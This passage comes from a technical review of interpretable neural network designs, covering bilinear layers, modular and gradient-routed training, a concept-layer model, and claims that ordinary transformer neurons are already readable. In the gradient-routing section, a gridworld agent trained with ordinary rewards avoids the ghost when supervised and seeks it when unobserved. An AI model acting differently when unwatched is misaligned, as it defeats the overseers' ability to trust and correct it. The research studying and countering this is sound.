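Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear layers and SwiGLU. Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with the product of two query-key scores. That model needed about 4% more data and had about 10% more parameters. Its attention ran slower than ordinary attention, which has highly optimised code, so Riggs compared the models as if each training step took the same time. Smaller versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings suited ordinary transformers of that size. Overall, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better.

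Developers may not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the need for new training as the main practical obstacle, since deployed models generally use gated layers, but Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its σ is x × sigmoid(βx) with β = 1. At β = 0, σ becomes x/2 and the layer is bilinear. They lowered β gradually to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same extra training without the change. That is a noticeable increase, but they tried only one schedule and the gap was still shrinking.

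A compromise is to put back a milder activation function. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes one and reports that it matches SwiGLU's performance while keeping the readable structure in the weights.

### Cleaner neurons or analysable weights

SoLU and top-k give researchers units they can label, but they have to check each label on examples, and it may fail on text they didn't try. The weights of a bilinear layer allow a stronger kind of claim. If a researcher keeps only the largest eigenvalues, the error for any input x is at most

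largest discarded eigenvalue (ignoring its sign) × ‖x‖²

If that eigenvalue is 0.01 and the input has length 10, the output can't be wrong by more than 1 for any text. Pearce and colleagues raise the possibility of proving bounds like this. Such bounds would be valuable for safety because they also cover situations nobody has tested.

Such a bound covers only one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of the first, so it involves products of four channels, and ten layers involve products of up to 1,024. Writing out every interaction in a whole model soon becomes impossible. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids writing them out by working with the layers' separate tables of weights, and can then compare entire transformers through their weights if their attention is also bilinear.

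Analysable weights also don't remove superposition. In the earlier example of three concepts stored 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, a bilinear layer that takes those two numbers as input has only two eigenvectors for each output. These must be perpendicular, so they can't line up with all three concepts. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors may be polysemantic, and suggest looking for sparse, non-perpendicular directions in the weights instead.

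Some of this analysis may apply to existing models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) find in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neurons in ordinary gated layers are approximately bilinear when strongly active.

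## Training networks to form separate modules

Bilinear layers make weights easier to analyse, but every part of the network can still affect every other part. In a modular network, researchers could study one part at a time. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are only loosely modular, since they share a residual stream and often mix topics. Other methods directly train networks to form separate modules. The designer may specify as little as a penalty on long connections or as much as the name of each concept. Penalties on connections separate the wiring, but the resulting modules often lack separate functions. Controlling which data trains each part works better, although the parts still overlap.

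### Making long connections expensive

In an ordinary network, the position of a neuron within its layer means nothing. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. In a brain, by contrast, a long connection takes up energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, copied this with brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position on a plane and minimises

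prediction loss + λ × (sum of d|w| over all connections)

where w is a connection's weight and d is the distance between the two neurons it joins. (Biases have a similar penalty.) If all distances were equal, this would be an ordinary penalty on large weights, which encourages sparsity but gives neurons no reason to form groups.

Small adjustments to the weights can leave neurons that work together stuck far apart. Every 200 steps, the program tries swapping the most important neurons with others in their layer, and keeps the swaps that reduce the penalty most. Suppose two inputs are at positions 0 and 2, with a neuron above each, and the layers are 0.1 apart. Each input connects only to the neuron above the other input, with a weight of 1. Each connection covers 2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, which adds up to 4.2 for the two connections. Swapping the neurons reduces the total to 0.2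 without changing what the network computes.

In one task, the network had to compute two formulas from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The trained network split into two visible parts, one connected to x₁ and x₃ and the other to x₂ and x₄. Its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a formula with several steps, the error rose about elevenfold, though only to 0.0013. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

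The two formulas share no inputs, so the separately wired parts of the network compute separate functions. The division of functions was less clear when Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The network formed three modules, which evidently depend on each other to reach the answer, since removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but three reliable voters would still reach the right answer after losing one.

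The separation is also only approximate. The diagrams include every connection, but the weakest appear as lines too thin to see. The program still multiplies whole dense matrices, so the method needs no special GPU code but saves no time. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment on an Apple M1 processor in at most two hours. The experiments included a two-layer transformer with 32 channels, far smaller than a useful language model.

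### Rewarding separate blocks of weights

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, let the designer choose the groups in advance. They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into groups, pair them up, and measure

C = (squared weights inside the paired groups) / (all squared weights)

Here is the small matrix used earlier, with neurons as rows and channels as columns:

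```
 1   1   2  -1
-2   1   1   1
-1   1   2  -1
 1  -2   1  -1
```

| Groups | Inside | All | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1–2 with channels 1–2, neurons 3–4 with channels 3–4 | 14 | 28 | 0.50 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 with channels 3–4, neurons 2 and 4 with channels 1–2 | 20 | 28 | 0.71 |
| The first grouping, with all weights between groups reduced to a tenth | 14 | 14.14 | 0.99 |

Golechha and colleagues used a clustering program to look for good groups in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With two groups, the network scored only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for random weights split into two equal groups, so ordinary training had produced very little separation.

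*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that small networks could become more separable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues later trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus λC, where C measures clusterability and λ sets its weight. Starting from groups found by a clustering program gave no lasting advantage, so they divided each layer into four equal blocks. They also trained a one-layer transformer that solved an addition task perfectly with completely separate blocks.

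The separation made circuits smaller. In the CIFAR-10 network, the circuit for recognising a class had on average 61% more parameters without modularity training than with it. The connections between blocks make up only about 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing them can't explain the difference by itself. But Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size only in small image networks, because searching for circuits in larger networks takes too much computing.

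The modularity training did not make the modules more specialised. One block of the modular CIFAR-10 network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks chosen in a network without the modularity training also specialised in particular classes. In a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions, blocks didn't specialise with or without the modularity training, and the modular version performed worse. In a modular GPT-2, no single block in the tested layer was enough to predict the right answer for 80% of samples.

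The first version of this work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), was more optimistic. The later paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". Golechha and colleagues suggest that the blocks may be the wrong size to match the tasks a network performs.

Another possible reason is that information leaks between blocks. A score of 0.99 still allows a weak connection between every pair of neurons and channels, and a later layer can amplify what passes through it. In the language models, the training separated only the MLP matrices, so attention could still mix information from different blocks before the next MLP.

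Leaks between blocks also affect a theoretical argument in the paper, which assumes that each concept stays within one block. A network with leaks doesn't guarantee this. According to the argument, dividing a layer should leave far fewer nearly perpendicular directions for storing concepts, because their number grows exponentially with width. If a whole layer had room for e²⁰ directions, or about 485 million, four separate quarters would have room for only 4 × e⁵, or about 600, which would leave much less superposition to untangle.

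Fully separate blocks would suit GPUs well. Dividing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into four blocks leaves four dense 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, which need a quarter of the arithmetic. This works only if the weights between blocks are exactly zero, and each neuron would still take input from up to 1,024 channels.

### Choosing which data trains which part

Neither penalty tells the network what its modules are for. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the designer decide which part of a network learns from which data. The network runs normally, but during backpropagation a mask blocks the training signal from reaching some parts. For an activation a, the program computes

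m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) is the same number, treated as a constant during training. The result is always a, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. If m is 1, the weights that produced a can learn from this example, and if m is 0, they can't learn through this activation. The designer sets m separately for different tokens or documents. These operations take little extra computing, and the matrices stay dense.

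The clearest demonstration used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0–4 train only the first 16 numbers and 5–9 only the last 16, and added a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. To check whether the last 16 numbers also held information about 0–4, they trained a separate decoder on those numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. This check is demanding because a network trained on only half of the digits can normally reconstruct the other half quite well.

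The method also gave meaning to a channel in the residual stream. In layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues let training on the word "California" affect only the first channel. That channel then raised the probability of "California" most, but it also raised the probabilities of "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. Adding a single number to the channel made the model write about California. The channel is easier to interpret than an ordinary one, although its meaning is broader than the word they chose.

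Cloud and colleagues call this broadening "absorption." They attribute it to the chosen region learning something that is also useful for related text. Because the region is active on that text, it reduces the error there, which leaves less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Absorption matters for removing a capability because nobody can label every relevant document. In a test with children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees. They added extra neurons, routed words from labelled forest stories to them, and deleted those neurons after training. When only some forest stories had labels, this removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. A model with one expert for forest stories and another for everything else failed unless every forest story had a label, because the unlabelled ones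 trained the general expert.

When every forest story was labeled, leaving those stories out of training was the most robust method. The routed model also got worse at predicting other stories, and its predictions worsened further as more text was routed.

A larger test with a 0.7-billion-parameter model shows that the separation can be incomplete. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and removed those neurons after training. They trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, then on two biology texts to see how easily the virology knowledge returned.

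| Text | Loss before removal | After removal | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Removing the neurons initially hurt performance on ordinary text even more than on biology, so the region also helped the model predict ordinary text. After the repair, perplexity on biology was about 20% higher than before the removal, compared with 3% higher on ordinary text. The loss on biology was still higher when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict them. But a rise of 0.18 in loss is far from complete removal, and retraining on two texts is a weak test of whether someone could restore the knowledge.

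The leak occurs partly because absorption requires the region to contribute to predictions on unlabelled text, so the rest of the network can come to depend on it. The experts in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, described earlier, could be removed from much larger models with less damage, but their separation also weakened with further training.

Cloud and colleagues also used routing to separate behaviours. They trained a program to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, where only the diamond was a desirable destination. Only some episodes were supervised, meaning that the training system could detect which one the program had reached, and the program could detect whether it was under supervision. Trained with ordinary rewards, the program learned to avoid the ghost under supervision and visit it otherwise. With routing, one expert learned to reach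 the diamond and another the ghost, so the researchers could use the diamond expert alone. With supervision for 5% of squares, routing worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much supervision. However, the task is very simple, and in a more complex setting a network might not behave coherently after one of its parts is removed.

The results of all these experiments are sensitive to the data, the region and the strength of the mask, which the designer has to choose. Cloud and colleagues also routed language one token at a time, which may not work for capabilities that depend on context.

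### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, specified much more in advance when it trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to represent more than 33,000 named concepts. In its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to training data. Steerling-8B is a text diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64.

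Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, explains the design. Language models helped create the list of concepts, and an annotation program labelled the training text with them. After the last transformer layer, Steerling-8B splits the residual stream h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible word is also the sum of three contributions, and each concept's share can be calculated exactly.

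The three parts always add up to h because ε is defined as h − k − u. The concept layer therefore doesn't alter the model's prediction when the model runs normally, and the split would be exact even if the concepts meant nothing. Their meaning must come from training, which rewards the model for matching the concept labels and randomly drops ε so that the model relies on it less. Guide Labs tried removing ε altogether in a smaller model, but kept it because performance suffered too much.

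The company reports that concepts account for 88% of the contributions to Steerling-8B's word scores, counting positive and negative contributions by size. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the model has about three times as many unnamed ones. Two very different models could have nearly the same score (the numbers are invented):

| | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Share from concepts |
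|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% |
| Second model | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 87.5% |

Researchers have to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, much as they do with SAE features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts for British spelling and for broken Unicode characters.

A named concept can also contain more than its name suggests. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Guide Labs penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the penalty detects only linear relationships and doesn't measure whether a concept contains something its label leaves out. In a human study, raters scored the concept labels slightly above human-written labels. However, they judged whether each label fitted a list of words from the training text,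 so the study doesn't test what the model's own concepts represent.

The layer also covers only the end of the computation. Everything before it is a dense transformer, and a list of final concepts doesn't show how the earlier layers computed them. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

Steering gives some evidence that the concept vectors affect the output. The company added them to the residual stream and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2:

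| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, before further training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before further training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did, but produced worse text. Before the further training, some less common concepts didn't activate at all, however strongly the company steered toward them. That training rewarded the model directly for responding to the added vectors and using words associated with them. The improvement therefore shows that developers can teach a model to respond to a concept vector, but not that the model uses that vector the same way without steering.

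The concept layer uses ordinary dense matrices and makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, both of which used more compute. The models also differ in their training data and general design, so the scores don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

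The company did isolate the concept layer's effect in smaller models, which it trained with and without the layer. It concludes that the layer raises loss only slightly and that the increase doesn't grow with scale. But those training runs used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B's used about 250 times as many. Comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained without the layer would measure the effect directly.

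Anyone can check the equations, but these measurements of performance, concept use and steering all come from Guide Labs. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it, which makes the comparisons harder to repeat. Other researchers could still test a concept by switching it off on ordinary text. If its label is accurate and complete, predictions related to that concept should get worse and others should barely change. Researchers could also check whether the unnamed concepts and the remainder still contain the information the named concept is supposed to hold.

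## Whether standard transformers are already readable

The case for sparse and modular designs rests on the assumption that ordinary transformers are too hard to interpret. In 2026 several researchers challenged this, arguing that neurons in standard language models are much easier to interpret than others in the field had believed, and that poor tools had made them seem more opaque than they are. Their evidence is fairly strong for single MLP neurons, but much weaker for how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

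### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's neurons instead of features from a sparse autoencoder. The main task was to match a verb to its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes".

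They estimated how much each MLP neuron affected this preference, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and held the rest at their average values. If m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means every MLP neuron is fixed at its average value. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with no neurons and 3.65 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 90%. Faithfulness depends only on the model's outputs, so it is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. Arora and colleagues also checked that the preference disappeared when they removed only the circuit.

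About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 did almost perfectly on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because many of them used the MLP's output (the values it writes to the residual channels) instead of its neurons. There is little reason to expect a single residual channel to mean anything, and circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output channels.

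The other reason is the method for estimating importance. The usual method averages a neuron's effect over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats some quantities, such as the attention weights, as constants for the current text. It needs only one backward pass and yielded smaller circuits.

They also ranked the neurons instead of searching for a combination that happened to work, so their circuits are less vulnerable to the accidents that Drori found. But the attention heads kept running normally, so these circuits don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb.

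In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

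These neurons clearly affect the answer, but the simplified account leaves out the other 234. The connections are even harder to interpret. On the verb task, Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Each connection is an estimated influence of one neuron on another, so the count isn't comparable with the nine single weights in Gao and colleagues' quote circuit. Still, a person couldn't follow 100,000 connections, and Arora and colleagues say that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many to interpret easily.

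### Cammarata's argument

The broadest challenge comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who had helped popularise the idea of superposition. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its most famous evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers often cited it as proof that neurons combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects suppress it.

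The other example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, which later layers would decode. He now says that no later neuron decodes that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, including dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the same pattern.

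Both new readings are plausible, and the V shape accounts for images that neither "cat" nor "car" would predict. But correcting two examples in one image network doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere.

His next premise is that weak tools made neurons look less interpretable than they were. Researchers used to generate an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. For InceptionV1, these images tended to drift towards dogs because its training photographs contained far more dogs than cars. Using early tools for language models, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

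In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, he now estimates the following:

| Finding | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In a gated MLP, a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. So a neuron with two unrelated meanings, one per sign, would count as two clean poles. He also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

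### Whether better architectures made networks readable

Poor tools don't fully explain why some layers are hard to read. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, its deep layers were still messy. He blames architectural faults that overloaded the later layers, and says that changes engineers later made to help deep layers learn made them more readable as a side effect.

| Network | Readable neurons in the last layer |
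|---|---|
| InceptionV1 in early studies | Almost none (about 5% by one estimate) |
| InceptionV1 with later improvements, same size and training data | 99–100% |
| ConvNeXt, a more recent image network | Above 99% |

Unlike ConvNeXt, the original InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information from an early layer has to pass through every layer in between to reach a later one. Transformers have always had a residual stream, which makes InceptionV1 a poor guide to them. This also means that designers had already made the most helpful changes before anyone proposed sparse transformers for interpretability.

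Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had neurons for more general concepts, such as one for cars instead of several for particular kinds of car.

高 reports a more extreme test, in which he reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops that ten separate neurons had previously divided by angle. This result fits superposition as well as the other account, because Elhage and colleagues' toy networks combined unrelated concepts only when those concepts were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph. A layer that has to represent thousands of rare objects would be a better test.

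Cammarata replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning grows in steps, like the branches of a tree. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This would make neurons less arbitrary, but not necessarily easy to use. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who knew only the first meaning would never guess the last. A long enough chain can connect almost any two concepts, so a researcher who proposes one should be able to predict a new branch before finding it. Following neurons through training, as Cammarata did, provides better evidence than inventing a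 connection afterwards.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several other researchers who were less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata himself accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

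### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

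If the model hardly needs weak activations, an explanation can leave most of them out, which addresses the worry that neuron labels ignore them. However, particular abilities can change a lot even when average loss rises only slightly, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested modified forms of attention.

Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does when it is strongly active by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron mainly responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

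AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

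The first test is fairly easy. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague label such as "American places" would do well, although it wouldn't separate Colorado from Utah. The second is much harder because the predicted values have to work inside the model. It also comes closer to testing what an explanation should achieve than the label scores for MoE-X or for Herbst and colleagues' experts do. The third shows that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, but not that they are complete.

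### Larger models use more neurons

All the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

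In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token is about 20 times as large:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
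| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the share when explaining a whole prediction. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person could not read 286,000 labels as an explanation. A narrow behaviour may need far fewer, as the verb circuits did.

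Part of the increase may come from the test itself. The test allows a model's loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a smaller absolute amount for larger models because their loss is lower. For example, the limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. Repeating the test with a fixed absolute limit would show how much of the increase this explains.

The study also corrects the figure for Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons as kept raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%, which fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

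(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, including the shared expert's, the model needed 12% of them. That is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3, so the dense models seem less sparse than the one Goodfire tested.

Another check supports the suspicion that routing made neurons look cleaner in Herbst and colleagues' results by sorting the text first. In two MoE models, the study replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from an ordinary clustering program. The neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent cleanness. The study hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

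### The choice of text

Another reply, from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that researchers want interpretability mainly for situations they haven't anticipated. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, nonsense, rare tokens that make a model behave strangely, or a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests asking whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

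This objection to Goodfire's evidence is fair, but it applies equally to the evidence for sparse models. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on short pieces of Python, and Korznikov and colleagues used children's stories. The tricks that fooled the bracket-counting model come closer to meeting the post's standard, because the explanation predicted the mistakes.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron can look polysemantic because researchers label it by the texts that activate it. An MLP neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can also study what that vector does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron helps the model produce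 "John", but an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure wouldn't include a neuron that contributes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

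A network with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the stream needs compression much more. The sizes make this plausible, since in Llama 3.1 8B about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 channels, or 112 neurons per channel.

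If Linsefors is right, a dense model's neurons could be readable even though the connections between them are not. Each neuron would have to extract its inputs from overlapping directions, using thousands of weights that mean little on their own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results are consistent with this, since very few single weights in their dense models had a reliable description.

### How much this weakens the case for new designs

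If most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function, the designs most affected are those meant mainly to give each neuron one meaning, such as SoLU, top-k activations and MoE-X. They would solve a smaller problem than their inventors thought. Elhage and colleagues' raters understood far fewer neurons in ordinary models than in SoLU models, but they judged each neuron quickly, and agents can now experiment on a neuron for much longer.

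Some evidence still favours sparse activations. The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model were much easier to describe than those in a dense model with the same loss. However, both models were tiny, and the descriptions came from a simpler method than Tigges and colleagues used. Applying the latter method to the same two models would show whether the gap comes from the neurons or from the way they were described.

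Weight sparsity has a stronger defence because it simplifies the connections, but its measured advantage may partly reflect the choice of units. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference in circuit size counts edges to and from individual residual channels, which have no natural meaning in a dense model. Arora and colleagues found that switching from MLP output channels to neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller in the same dense model. Researchers could test this explanation by counting only the neurons that each of Gao and colleagues' models needs for a task.

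Goodfire's main sparsity figure is also hard to use as an argument against redesign, because it comes from a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Engineers adopted that form of sparsity for efficiency, and it may have helped make the neurons readable. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that gated MLPs and expert layers have been making standard models sparser anyway. However, Cammarata found dense and MoE models about equally readable.

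For some purposes, labelled neurons may be enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detection. None of this required training a new model, which is the main expense of weight sparsity.

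Labels are much less useful for showing that a model will never do something. A researcher would have to know how the model's neurons combine on untested texts and account for the activations that the labels leave out. Weight sparsity makes this analysis easier, though so far only for simple tasks in small models.
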